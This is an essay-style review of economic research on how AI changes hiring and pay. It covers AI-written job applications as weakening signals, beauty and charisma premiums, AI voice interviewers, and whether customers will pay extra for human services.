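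These figures measure the amount of work and money, so they are weak evidence of whether customers are as satisfied with AI as with a person. They also come from Klarna, which has promoted its use of AI to investors. The fall in headcount covers the whole company, so it doesn't show how many service jobs AI replaced, and it may exclude the outsourced agents. Still, if the savings are roughly right, Klarna had good reason to keep the chatbot even after its chief executive complained about quality.

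Siemiatkowski has said Klarna must make clear to customers that there will "be always a human if you want". In June 2025 he said the company would use people to offer VIP customer service (Davis, 2025, *Klarna CEO says company will use humans to offer VIP customer service*). To keep the first promise, Klarna needs enough staff to serve any customer who asks for a person, whatever the cost. If it instead reserves human service for valued customers, a smaller group of skilled agents may do well while AI handles most routine enquiries.

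## Written applications once AI can write them

If AI can help a new support agent write like an experienced one, it can do the same for a job applicant. But employers read applications mainly to judge the applicant, and a good letter is less useful for that when anyone can produce one.

### What an employer learns from a letter

Economists call such a letter a signal, something expensive, laborious or hard to fake that an employer uses to infer ability. Michael Spence set out the theory in 1973. Suppose a letter tailored to the job takes an able worker one hour and a less able worker four, and either would spend up to two hours to improve their chance of being hired (these numbers are invented). Only the able worker will write the letter, so the employer can pick out the able applicants even if the letters contain no useful facts. If AI cuts the time to one minute for both, everyone sends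 a tailored letter and the employer learns nothing from it.

In a theoretical model, Vaccari (2026), *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, shows that if AI leaves some difference between the two workers, the able one can still stand out, but doing so may take more work than before. To continue the example, suppose a page of tailored material now takes the able worker 10 minutes and the less able worker 12. The less able worker will spend up to two hours matching an application, which is enough for ten pages. The able worker therefore has to send eleven, which takes 110 minutes. That is nearly twice as long as it took to prove their ability before AI, even though each page now takes a sixth of the time.

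### Tailored proposals on Freelancer.com

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested the theory on Freelancer.com, where workers apply for short jobs with a written proposal and a price. They studied about 61,000 small coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications. In April 2023 the site gave paying members a tool that writes a proposal in one click. Employers cannot see who has used it.

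Galdin and Silbert measured tailoring by having a language model score each proposal against its job post, giving 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine questions. Five questions covered engagement with the particular job, such as whether the worker understood its goal and avoided boilerplate. The other four covered general quality, including relevant experience, clear English and a professional tone. The first five counted double, and a proposal nearly identical to another by the same worker scored zero on them. The researchers then rescaled the total to run from 0 to 18.

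Before ChatGPT, scoring one standard deviation higher for tailoring a proposal improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $25.67, when the average bid was about $149. Employers seem to have valued engagement with the job rather than polish, because general quality alone had no detectable value to them. Workers scored higher when they spent longer on a proposal, and they were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. A tailored proposal therefore showed that the worker had made some effort, although workers spent only a minute and a half on average.

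Proposals written with the site's AI tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. By 2024, a score one standard deviation higher was worth only $14.85 to employers, and the effect of each extra point on hiring had fallen by almost two thirds. Scores varied more than before, but they no longer predicted who would do the job well. The time a worker spent on a proposal still did, but employers could no longer infer it from the text. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer scored lower.

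### A simulated market without the signal

AI may also have changed the jobs themselves or how fast people could do them, so these comparisons don't show who lost work because of the weaker signal. Galdin and Silbert therefore modelled the market as it was before ChatGPT. Each worker has an ability and a cost of doing the job, and abler workers find it easier to put effort into a proposal. Workers choose a price and an amount of effort that balance the cost against the chance of being hired. The researchers estimated that chance from real hiring decisions, then inferred the ability and cost that would make each worker's price and time spent sensible choices.

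Finally, they simulated the same market without informative proposals. In the simulation, workers compete on price, and employers judge ability only from reputation, country and how soon the worker applied.

| Outcome | Change when proposals carry no information |
|---|---|
| Hiring rate of the ablest fifth of workers | 19% fall |
| Hiring rate of the least able fifth | 14% rise |
| Average price of the winning bid | 5% fall |
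| Workers' total benefit from the market | 4% fall |
| Employers' total benefit | Rise of less than 1% |

The most able workers lose out partly because they tend to have higher costs, so they can't easily compete on price. Reputation and other visible characteristics don't help them much, because they explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. Employers are about as well off as before, because they hire less able workers but pay them less.

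The simulation has two main limits. It estimates ability from the effort people put into proposals, so an excellent programmer who hates writing applications would count as less able. It also removes the signal completely, whereas real employers still placed some value on tailoring in 2024, so AI alone may have hurt able workers less than it did in the simulation.

### Why applicants use a tool that weakens the signal

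Cui, Dias and Ye (*Signaling in the Age of AI*, 2025) studied what happened when Freelancer.com introduced its writing tool. They analysed 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023. Only workers on certain membership plans could use the tool, so the researchers compared how results changed for workers with and without access. They measured tailoring by how closely the distinctive words in a letter matched those in the job post.

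Using the tool made letters 1.31 standard deviations more tailored, and workers whose letters had been the most generic benefited most from access to it. Workers with access also became 5.2% more likely to get a callback, which on this site means a private chat with the employer. Cui and colleagues call this gain suggestive, because it could disappear if the two groups' callback rates had been diverging for other reasons.

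There is clearer evidence that tailoring became a weaker signal. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%, and the link with job offers disappeared. The callback link weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool, so employers may have recognised some of them. It also weakened by 36% for letters written without the tool, which suggests that people who wrote their own letters lost some of the benefit of tailoring.

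AI can help each applicant who uses it while making tailored letters less useful to employers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people apply for a job, 20 of them are able, and at first only those 20 send tailored letters. If one less able applicant uses AI to write one, 20 of the 21 tailored letters still come from able people, so an employer who knows this will think she is 95% likely to be able. She gains a lot, and each able applicant loses very little. If all 80 less able applicants do the same, only 20% of tailored letters come from able people, and the employer might as well choose at random. Nobody gains by giving up AI then, because a generic letter would look careless. The able applicants have lost their advantage, and the others are better off than when the lack of a tailored letter showed they were less able.

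Cui and colleagues found no clear change in overall hiring, completed jobs or wages in the five months after the launch. Pay fell by 5% in Galdin and Silbert's simulation, but the real employers could still learn something from letters and could give more weight to workers' records.

Putting effort into an application may still help. Workers submitted more than three quarters of the AI-written letters within a minute of generating them. When a worker spent about three minutes longer than usual on editing, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, a large difference given the average of 0.44%. However, people probably edit more carefully when a job suits them, so the editing may not have caused the difference.

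### Better letters without more interviews

Results from conventional hiring are less encouraging for applicants who use AI. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues asked 137 students at two Dutch universities to write cover letters for entry-level jobs at four large companies, including Philips and PwC. In spring 2024 they randomly chose some of the students to use ChatGPT 3.5, after a ten-minute guide to writing prompts. Recruiters from the companies then rated the letters without knowing about the experiment.

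The recruiters rated letters from students with ChatGPT more than 0.2 standard deviations higher, with the largest gains for weaker applicants. But they were no more likely to say they would interview those students. ChatGPT mostly improved standard parts such as the introduction and conclusion, whereas the recruiters cared most about motivation and clarity. Students repeatedly asked ChatGPT for help explaining why they wanted the job, but this part did not improve significantly. ChatGPT also reduced grammatical mistakes by 39%, but its longer words made the letters harder to read.

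This is consistent with the possible gain in callbacks on Freelancer.com, because an experiment with 137 students could easily miss a 5% improvement. The recruiters also only stated how likely they were to offer an interview. A newer model might write a better account of an applicant's motivation, though the account would still depend on what the applicant told the model.

In a second experiment, Abbas Nejad and colleagues had 401 recruiters rate some of the letters. When recruiters knew which applicants had used AI, they gave higher ratings to the best letters written without it and were more likely to invite their writers to the next stage. But recruiters who had to guess which letters involved AI did no better than chance. People who write well may therefore benefit from writing their own letters, but only if the employer can tell that they did.

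### Does AI remove an unfair penalty?

A letter can also be an unfair test. An employer who rejects a good accountant because of clumsy English has made a mistake that AI could prevent. Whether AI makes applications more or less informative then depends on whom it helps most. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) express the quality of an application, s, as

s = a + e + G × g + ε

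Here a is the applicant's effort, e is expertise, g is how much AI improves this person's application, and ε is chance. G is 1 if AI is available and 0 otherwise. The employer sees only s but knows whether AI is available.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an expert's application would score 8 without AI and a novice's would score 4. If AI adds 1 point to the expert's score and 4 to the novice's, the scores become 9 and 8, and a little luck can reverse the order. If AI adds 3 points to the expert's score and 1 to the novice's, the scores become 11 and 5, and the employer can tell the applicants apart more easily than without AI.

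In 2023, Cowgill and colleagues had 343 people write job applications or start-up pitches, both for a field they had worked in and for one they had not. They wrote each one first without ChatGPT and then with it. Another 801 people with relevant experience judged how likely each writer was to have worked in the field. Unlike most employers, these evaluators knew which texts had been written with ChatGPT.

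Cowgill and colleagues' evidence that ChatGPT increased screening errors is mixed. They report an increase of 4% to 9%, but the 4% is a rise in how uncertain the evaluators were. The 9% comes from the logarithm of the squared error, which gives extra weight to changes in small errors. The average squared error rose by only about 1%, which could be due to chance.

For writers from non-English-speaking countries, ChatGPT made the evaluators more accurate, because it helped experts more than novices. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that people who have worked in a field know its English vocabulary, so they can get more out of ChatGPT even if their general English is weak. On this evidence, AI can help employers see the expertise of people who struggle to express it.

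A 2021 experiment by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton supports the same conclusion. It randomly gave job seekers on a freelance website a tool that suggested corrections to their own text. Only about a fifth of the job seekers came from English-speaking countries. According to Cui and colleagues, the tool improved their chances of finding work without making employers less satisfied. It could make a worker's real experience easier to understand, but it could not write a tailored application for someone who had barely read the job post.

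Fluent AI-written proposals will not remove every disadvantage, because employers on the site can still see a worker's country. Galdin and Silbert estimate that a worker from South Asia had to bid about $49 less than a worker of the same estimated ability from an English-speaking country to be equally attractive to employers. They cannot tell how much of this gap comes from prejudice and how much from real differences that proposals don't show.

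### What employers use instead

The best-supported change is that employers rely more on reviews and past work. Cui and colleagues found that after Freelancer.com launched its tool, the link between a worker's reputation score and callbacks became 22% stronger, although the link with final job offers did not clearly change. Galdin and Silbert estimate a similar shift over a longer period. They value each characteristic as the price cut that would improve a worker's chances by the same amount.

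| One standard deviation more of | Value before ChatGPT | Value in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Reputation | $27.96 | $46.24 |

This favours established workers. Newcomers have no reviews, and a carefully tailored proposal used to be one way to make up for that. Meanwhile, the share of applications sent by people who had never been hired on the site rose from 13% to 21%.

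Employers may also choose workers by price. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, studied contracts on Upwork, another freelance website. After ChatGPT's release, clients hiring for the kinds of work most exposed to AI gave less weight to the skills and experience in workers' profiles and more to hourly rates. Clients may have stopped trusting the profiles or decided that AI made workers' skills matter less. Employers on Freelancer.com did not become clearly more sensitive to price in either study, so this shift may not be general.

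There is some evidence that employers want more checks. In experiments by Cowgill and colleagues, evaluators said they would pay about $39 for further information, such as a background check, when the writer had used ChatGPT, and about $37 when the writer had not. The difference is small, and the evaluators were not making real hiring decisions.

Employers could instead use tests and trial periods, which let them watch the person work. In Vaccari's model, a supervised work trial separates able from less able workers better than a written application does. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin recommends live conversations, live tests and short trial contracts. An employer could, for instance, hire someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest. The freelance studies do not show how far employers in general have moved towards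 tests, referrals or interviews. On Freelancer.com, the share of jobs for which employers chatted with at least one applicant stayed about the same after the tool arrived.

Each alternative to a written application has its own biases, and Columbia Business School warns that employers must guard against them when they change their screening methods. Referrals favour well-connected applicants. A live interview is harder to hand over to a chatbot than a letter, but it lets the employer judge an applicant's looks, accent and manner as well as the answers.

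## Looks, voice and manner in hiring and pay

A shift towards live interviews would give looks and voice more weight in hiring, and Cowen expects charisma and appearance to matter more throughout a career. Economists have found over decades of research that good-looking people earn more, but they disagree about how much of the difference comes from looks and whether employers benefit from paying it.

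### How much more good-looking people earn

Daniel Hamermesh and Jeff Biddle published the best-known early estimates of how looks affect pay in 1994. They used three North American surveys from the 1970s and early 1980s in which interviewers rated each person's looks. Workers with above-average looks earned about 10% to 15% more than those with below-average looks. The gap hardly changed when Hamermesh and Biddle allowed for how much contact with people a job involved, so they concluded that it came mostly from employers' own preference for attractive staff, which economists call taste-based discrimination.

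Looks themselves may add much less to earnings than the average estimate implies. *Beauty and Professional Success* (Bortnikova, Havranek and Irsova, 2024) combined 1,159 estimates from 67 studies conducted outside the laboratory. On average, one standard deviation more beauty was associated with 4.3% higher earnings or productivity. But researchers may be more likely to doubt and redo an analysis if it shows that beauty lowers pay than if it shows a surprisingly large premium. Correcting for this publication bias reduced the average to 2.9% or less. Among people with similar cognitive ability, the premium was close to zero in every occupation except sex work.

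Bortnikova and colleagues infer that beauty and intelligence are correlated, perhaps for genetic reasons, although they accept that direct evidence is inconclusive. The correlation could also come from how teachers treat children. *Why Beauty Matters* (Mobius and Rosenblat, 2006) cites research in which teachers expected more of good-looking children and gave more attention to pupils they thought had potential. If that attention improves test scores, comparing adults with equal scores leaves out part of the effect of their looks.

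### Jobs that involve other people

An average across all jobs could also hide a larger pay premium for looks in some of them. *Beauty, Job Tasks, and Wages* (Stinebrickner, Stinebrickner and Sullivan, 2018) followed 506 graduates of Berea College in Kentucky, which mainly serves students from low-income families. In annual surveys, the graduates reported their pay and how much of their working time they spent dealing with people, information or objects. Fifty evaluators rated each graduate's looks from a college ID photograph.

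For women, they estimated

log(wage) = −0.053P − 0.006A + 0.103(A × P) + 0.053G

leaving out the terms for age and a constant. P is 1 if the woman's main task is dealing with people and 0 otherwise. A is her attractiveness and G her college grades, both in standard deviations. In jobs that are not mainly about people, one standard deviation more attractiveness goes with about 0.6% lower pay, which is indistinguishable from zero. In people jobs the 0.103 also applies, so pay is about 10% higher. Men's pay was 6.8% higher in people jobs, with no clear premium in information jobs.

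If employers simply enjoyed having attractive staff around, they would presumably pay for looks in both kinds of job. Stinebrickner and colleagues think earlier researchers missed the difference because they guessed a worker's tasks from the occupation, and people with the same job title can do very different tasks.

The premium in people jobs could still arise because attractive people communicate better, customers prefer them, or employers wrongly expect them to perform better. Customers' preferences are unlikely to explain all of it, because the premium was about the same in jobs that mostly involve colleagues, such as supervising, as in serving and selling. But they may explain some of it, since Biddle and Hamermesh found in 1998 that the premium was no smaller for self-employed lawyers, who have no boss to favour them.

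A 10% premium in people jobs is hard to reconcile with an average close to zero. Differences in ability do not seem to explain the Berea result, because the overall premium for women barely changed when the researchers controlled for college entrance test scores. But the sample is small and comes from one college. Bortnikova and colleagues found that "dressy" occupations did not account for the differences between studies, though that label is a crude guide to how someone spends the day. A premium in people jobs is plausible, but it may well be smaller than 10%.

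*The ‘beauty bias’ in the service industry is inconsistent and sometimes backfires* (Petrova, 2025) describes a synthesis of more than 50 years of research on service workers. Customers rated attractive staff moderately higher on average, but the effect varied widely and was sometimes negative.

### Confidence, voice and mistaken beliefs

Mobius and Rosenblat ran an experiment in which looks could not help anyone do the job. In Tucumán, Argentina, 165 students acted as workers who solved computer mazes for 15 minutes, and another 165 acted as employers. Each employer estimated how many mazes five workers would solve, and the estimates largely determined the workers' pay. Employers lost money for inaccurate estimates, so they had a reason to be honest. High-school students rated everyone's looks from photographs. Better-looking workers solved no more mazes than others, but employers expected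 them to solve more.

| What the employer had besides a résumé | Extra pay for one standard deviation more beauty |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No clear premium |
| A photograph, a phone call, or both | 12–13% |
| A photograph and a face-to-face interview | 17% |

The phone result is the most surprising, because those employers never saw the worker. Confidence partly explains it. Before starting, workers predicted how many mazes they would solve, and those one standard deviation better-looking predicted 13% to 16% more. Employers who spoke to workers paid more to the confident ones. Attractive workers also seem to have had other speaking or social skills that impressed employers over the phone.

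Mobius and Rosenblat attribute 15% to 20% of the beauty premium to workers' confidence, about 40% to what employers heard apart from confidence, and about 40% to what they saw. These shares are approximate, because employers who both saw and heard a worker did not pay twice the premium of those who only saw or only heard one. The difference between phone and face-to-face interviews could also be due to chance.

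Confidence may be easier to change than looks. In the experiment, workers who expected to solve eight mazes instead of the average seven earned about 4% more from employers who spoke to them. But nobody received training, so this does not show what a course in confident speaking would achieve. Workers' confidence also partly reflected their actual ability. If everyone learned to sound confident, employers could infer less from it, as with tailored letters.

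Charisma can also mean an ability to make other people work harder, which the experiment could not test because everyone solved mazes alone. Lawson (2025), in *‘Beauty bias’ strongly shapes who we view as leaders*, reports on an analysis of 65 studies in which looks had a surprisingly strong effect on who people saw as leadership material, even though someone can look like a leader and lead poorly.

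Employers may drop their mistaken beliefs about workers once they see them perform. Deryugina and Shurchkov tested this at Harvard with 180 employers and 178 workers in *Now you see it, now you don't* (2015). The employers saw photographs and short résumés, predicted how well each worker would do, and bid against each other to hire them. For a bargaining task, one standard deviation more attractiveness raised the wage offer by 26.5%. Attractive workers received no such premium for data analysis or data entry, and the most attractive received lower offers for data entry.

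The employers expected attractive people to bargain better, and this belief accounted for the whole premium. Attractive people did not bargain better, even though the bargainers could see each other's pictures. When the employers learned how everyone had performed and bid again, the premium for bargaining disappeared.

An employer in a laboratory experiment gets a clear score within minutes, whereas a law firm may take years to find out whether a charming recruit is good at the job. Deryugina and Shurchkov cite some evidence of the same pattern outside the laboratory. In a study of Finnish parliamentary elections, good looks helped new candidates but not incumbents, whom voters could judge on their record.

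### What AI could do to the premium

Whether AI makes looks more valuable depends on why looks raise pay. Suppose they add 10% to pay in jobs that involve dealing with people and nothing in other jobs. If AI takes over enough information work to raise the share of those jobs from 60% to 80% (invented shares), the average premium rises from 6% to 8%, assuming all jobs pay the same. The average could rise this way even if looks became no more valuable within any job, but not if chatbots also took over customer contact.

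If the premium instead reflects employers' mistaken beliefs, better information about performance should reduce it. Employers on Freelancer.com already rely more on workers' reputations, but looks could keep their value longer when people apply for a first job.

Better measurement of performance would not remove a pay premium for looks that comes from customers' preferences. If clients buy more from attractive salespeople, an employer who ignores looks and pays only for results will still pay attractive staff more. The firm benefits from the extra sales, but if they come from a competitor, the economy as a whole gains little.

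None of these studies shows that AI has raised the return to looks or charisma. Bortnikova and colleagues' review found no apparent upward trend in newer data, but it includes studies only up to February 2024 and so provides little evidence about the effects of generative AI. The Brighter Side of News' *The Beauty Premium* describes research on more than 43,000 MBA graduates that found a 2.4% premium over 15 years. This is evidence of a small advantage in business careers, but a single average over 15 years does not show whether AI has changed it.

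### Interviews with an AI voice agent

AI is also starting to conduct the job interviews in which looks, voice and manner matter. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a large experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm hiring for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The firm received about 70,000 applications and randomly assigned eligible applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The agent followed the same interview guide as the human recruiters and told applicants that it was AI. Applicants also took a language and analytical test, and human recruiters made every hiring decision.

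| Share of applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Were still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The group interviewed by AI had 12% more offers, 18% more starts and 17% more people in work a month later. About 82% of those who started in each group stayed for the month, so AI interviews led to more hires but did not make each hire more likely to stay. AI interviews also took place much sooner after people applied, which may have helped the firm recruit applicants before its competitors did.

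Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in a newer version of the paper, report that the extra hires did not come with lower productivity. They think AI interviews helped by being more consistent and drawing out more relevant information. In the 2025 version, AI-led interviews covered 6.8 topics on average and human-led ones 5.5. Human recruiters were also much more likely than the AI to end an interview early because an applicant did not meet a requirement.

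When offered a choice, 78% of applicants chose to be interviewed by AI. Convenience was probably one reason, because they could do the AI interview at any time, including straight after the invitation. Those who chose AI had slightly lower test scores. Applicants rated AI and human interviews similarly overall, though they found AI less natural. Five percent of AI interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to a machine. After an AI interview, 3.3% of applicants reported sex discrimination, compared with 6.0% after a human one.

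Job seekers elsewhere may be less willing. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites evidence that many people doubt whether hiring algorithms are fair and effective, and that American workers are more worried than hopeful about AI at work.

There are signs that AI interviews favour somewhat different people. Recruiters gave fewer low scores and more middling ones to interviews conducted by AI, but no more high scores. The change therefore helped applicants who would otherwise have made a poor impression, without further helping the most impressive. Recruiters also relied less on the interview and more on the language test when deciding, which would hurt applicants who talk well but test badly. Applicants who scored one standard deviation higher on the interview were 10.0 percentage points more likely to get an offer after a human interview, and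 7.1 points more likely after an AI interview. For the language test, the difference rose from 11.5 to 13.7 points.

Jabarian does not think AI gave an advantage to people with weak social skills. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, he points out that the people hired did well with customers. But their average performance cannot show whether the same kinds of people got jobs through AI and human interviews. To find out, researchers would need to measure applicants' looks and charisma separately and compare how much each helped in the two kinds of interview.

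AI interviews could also reduce the effect of a person's accent, because the voice agent turns speech into text before generating a reply, and a recruiter who reads only the transcript cannot hear the applicant. An accent could still be a disadvantage if the software transcribed it less accurately. Jabarian told Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?* that the next study would match the AI interviewer's accent to the applicant's. That could show whether applicants respond better to a familiar voice, which is a separate question from whether recruiters mark applicants down for their accents.

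Replacing a human interviewer with AI does not guarantee a fairer judgement of manner. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, warns that an AI interview can be fluent and still reward a communication style unrelated to the job. Applicants may also learn what AI interviewers respond to and practise it.

Jabarian thinks voice AI is, for now, best suited to structured roles that firms fill in large numbers. Cowen's examples of work where charisma will be valuable are mostly law and consulting, where firms have more reason to keep meeting candidates in person. Charm could therefore help applicants less than it does now for call-centre jobs, but just as much for partnerships.

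## Whether buyers will pay for a human

A worker without charm or good looks could still keep a job if customers want a person to do it. Alex Imas, the University of Chicago economist behind the term "relational sector", thinks this preference could keep many people in work even if machines learn to make everything people make now. He is also director of AGI (artificial general intelligence) economics at Google DeepMind. His argument depends on richer people wanting more human involvement and being willing to pay for it when a machine does the job as well. The evidence that people want human involvement is better than the evidence that they will pay for it.

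### From cheap goods to human services

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas (2026) expects AI to make commodities, meaning anything whose value lies in the product and not in who made it, cheaper. He argues that people will spend much of what they save on things where a human is part of the value, such as teaching, care, therapy and hospitality, and that jobs will shift to that work. He compares this to farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. Machines made food cheap, but people can only eat so much, so they spent a smaller share of their income on it and workers moved to factories and then to services.

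Economists describe such shifts with income elasticity, the percentage change in demand for something when incomes rise by 1% and prices stay the same. If incomes rose 10% and people bought 15% more restaurant meals (invented figures), the income elasticity of restaurant meals would be 1.5. Anything with an elasticity above 1 takes a growing share of the budget as people get richer. When elasticities differ between products, rich and poor households divide their budgets differently even at the same prices, and economists call demand non-homothetic.

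Baumol's cost disease also moves spending towards services. A haircut takes about as long as it did decades ago, but barbers' pay has to keep up with pay in jobs where machines have raised output, or barbers would leave. Haircuts therefore become more expensive relative to factory goods, and if people keep getting them, they spend a larger share of their money on haircuts. Imas welcomes this effect, which people usually complain about, because the extra spending keeps people employed.

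Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, built a model that separates the two forces. Their demand formula implies that

(spending on services) / (spending on goods) = k × (p_s/p_g)^(1−σ) × C^((1−σ)(ε_s−ε_g))

Here p_s and p_g are the prices of services and goods, C is how much people can afford overall, and k is a constant. σ measures how readily people swap one for the other, and ε is higher for products with a higher income elasticity. When σ is below 1, the cost disease raises the ratio through the price term. If σ were 0.5, for example, a fourfold rise in the relative price of services would double the ratio. The last term is the income effect, which raises the ratio as people get richer if ε is higher for services than for goods.

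Comin and colleagues fitted the model to postwar data from 39 countries. In their 2020 draft, income effects account for over 73% of the shift in employment between agriculture, manufacturing and services that the model predicts. Imas, citing the 2021 published version, puts the figure at over 75% of observed structural change. Comin and colleagues note that Timo Boppart, using a different model, found a smaller role for income, with supply and demand contributing about equally.

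Even if the higher figure is right, it covers services in general, including banking and phone contracts, where few customers care whether a human is involved. Imas therefore adds figures on household spending. In 2022 the top fifth of American households by income spent about 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth, and the ratio was much larger for in-person dining, entertainment and education. But a family that wants good schooling today has to buy human labour, because no machine offers the same thing. Its spending shows that it values the schooling, not that it would still pay for a teacher if AI taught just as well.

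### Paying for what others can't have

Part of Imas's answer is that people want some things because other people want them, an idea he takes from the French philosopher René Girard. It is harder to have enough status than enough food, because status depends on what everyone else has. Imas expects spending on exclusive things to keep growing as incomes rise.

*Superiority Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023) tested this with a custom T-shirt. The experimenter put 118 participants into groups of four, six or eight and asked each to write down the most they would pay. The experimenter then drew a price at random, and everyone who had named a higher figure bought a shirt at the drawn price. This rule gave participants a reason to answer truthfully, because understating their maximum risked missing a good deal and overstating it risked overpaying. In some sessions,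 the experimenter first rolled a die to bar one to three people from buying. The median participant was willing to pay $5 in those sessions and $2.50 when everyone could buy.

In a second experiment, 274 people took part in auctions for a single shirt. Barring people at random raised the average bid by $0.78, even though the remaining bidders had fewer rivals. The effect was much weaker when the people barred were those who wanted the shirt least. Buyers seem to have enjoyed owning something that others wanted but could not get.

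This shows that people will pay for exclusivity, but the shirt was identical in every session and the experiment didn't compare human work with a machine's. A company could make exclusive goods with AI too. Imas and Graelin Mandel therefore asked people to bid real money for art prints. They described each print as made by a person or by AI, and as unique or one of many. According to Imas, being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made art and 21% to the value of AI-generated art.

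These percentages measure gains from scarcity, not how much more people paid for a human's work. If human and AI prints from a large run both sold for $10 (an invented price), unique prints would sell for $14.40 and $12.10 respectively. The human artist would then have a 19% price advantage on unique work but none on the large run. However, Imas described the AI result differently in a debate with the economist Philip Trammell on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast (Patel, in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*), where he said that AI prints were worth no less when there were 500 of them. In both accounts, scarcity added more to the human work, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

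### Liking human work and paying for it

People consistently say they prefer human work. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, who rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had written it or helped write it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews similar results for paintings, music and news headlines.

People lose nothing by giving a low rating, though. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people part of a short story, labelled as written by a human or by AI. Participants rated the story lower when it had the AI label, but they were willing to give up as much money and do as much work to read the rest as when it had the human label.

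The most detailed test with real money supports the same conclusion. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, set up a market for simple computer games with 1,025 participants in the United States. Human producers improved a basic game by giving instructions to an AI coding agent over three rounds, testing the game as they went. For comparison, an AI model wrote a single set of instructions for the same agent without testing the result. Other participants then said how much they would pay to play the new game for at least a minute instead of the basic one.

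In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for games that AI designed alone and 37 cents for those that people designed. Games by professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, also did worse than AI's. Before seeing AI's ideas, the professionals expected to beat it by 17 cents.

To test whether buyers cared about human involvement in itself, Conlon and Schwardmann told some of them who had designed each game. AI's lead was 6.8 cents among buyers who were not told and 6.0 cents among those who were, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Buyers who were told remembered the designer correctly for 93% of games, so they had not missed the label. Learning that their money would go to the human producer also made no difference.

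The result is discouraging for people who hope to sell ordinary creative work with a "made by a human" label. But AI wrote the code for every game, so buyers were choosing between AI alone and AI with a human giving instructions. A game programmed by hand might have earned a premium. The games were also cheap and their makers anonymous, and Conlon and Schwardmann doubt that the finding extends to star musicians or authors. They add that buyers might pay more if they knew the producer, which would be a preference for a particular person.

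In experiments described by Columbia Business School, people placed a higher value on art labelled as human-made only when they saw it next to art labelled as AI-made. That could help a painter in a gallery that sells both. The lack of a comparison is unlikely to explain the result for games, because many of those buyers saw both kinds.

### From art prints to nursing

Art is probably where a human maker matters most. Conlon and Schwardmann cite research by Armin Granulo and colleagues, who found that people prefer human to robotic labour more strongly for symbolic purchases, which express something about the buyer. The 44% gain for a unique print is weak evidence of what patients would pay for nursing, because few patients value a nurse more because other patients cannot have one.

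For services, Imas's argument relies more on people's desire for empathy and contact. Participants in the empathy experiments showed some of that desire, but they were not paying. In other services people may prefer AI, as most job applicants in the Philippines did when they could choose between a human and an AI interviewer.

"We don't have any data," Imas told Patel, and he described the study that economists need. Researchers would ask people what they would pay for a medical appointment in which machines do everything, and for one in which a doctor still delivers the diagnosis and offers support. The difference between the two prices would be the value of the human part. The relational sector could be big if that difference is large enough in enough jobs, but Imas accepts that his account fails if it is small.

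Hospitals, insurers and school authorities often decide how many nurses and teachers to employ, and they may not count everything that patients and pupils value. Even a good study of patients would leave these decision-makers out. But licensing and liability rules can keep doctors and lawyers in their jobs even if no customer cares whether a human does the work. Trammell expects those rules to fade once AI outperforms the people they protect.

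Customers' attitudes to AI also differ and may change. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports a survey on the reverse question of what people would pay to have AI take over everyday and work tasks. People who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay something, but among those who would pay, trust did not clearly predict how much. These are stated intentions, but they suggest that a human service could lose customers as trust in AI spreads, even if those who stay would pay as much as before.

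Imas wants to move the discussion away from art. "Starbucks workers are not performers," he told Fortune (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason*). He points out that education, care, hospitality and similar sectors already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. Customers in these fields might value a human, but the employment figure doesn't show that they would pay extra for one, and some of those workers presumably never meet a customer.

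His main example from business is Starbucks, which cut staff and automated more of its work to protect thin profit margins, then decided that this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, credited handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats with persuading customers to stay. The case shows that a large company can lose by cutting staff too far, but Starbucks changed several things at once. Better seats do not add human contact, and extra baristas may also shorten the queue. Customers could buy from a human both before and after the extra hiring, so their behaviour does not show what they would pay to avoid a machine. Starbucks told Fortune that it is still expanding its use of AI where this helps staff and customers.

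### More spending does not mean higher pay

If customers do want humans, service workers' earnings depend on how much money moves into services and how many people compete for it. Suppose a household spends 60 on commodities and 40 on human services. If AI cuts commodity prices by three quarters and the household buys twice as many, it spends 30 on commodities (60 × 2 × ¼) and has 70 left for services.

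If the number of service workers stays the same and they receive all of this money, their pay rises by 75%. But workers who have lost jobs in commodity production will look for work in services. If they double the number of service workers, twice as many people share 70 instead of 40, and each earns 12.5% less than before. In this example, pay rises only if this supply response increases the service workforce by less than 75%.

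Workers who earn less can still buy more, because prices have fallen too. The table therefore compares pay with the cost of everything the household used to buy. It assumes that each service worker serves as many customers as before, so the price of a service rises and falls with pay.

| Outcome | Same number of service workers | Twice as many |
|---|---|---|
| Money pay | 75% rise | 12.5% fall |
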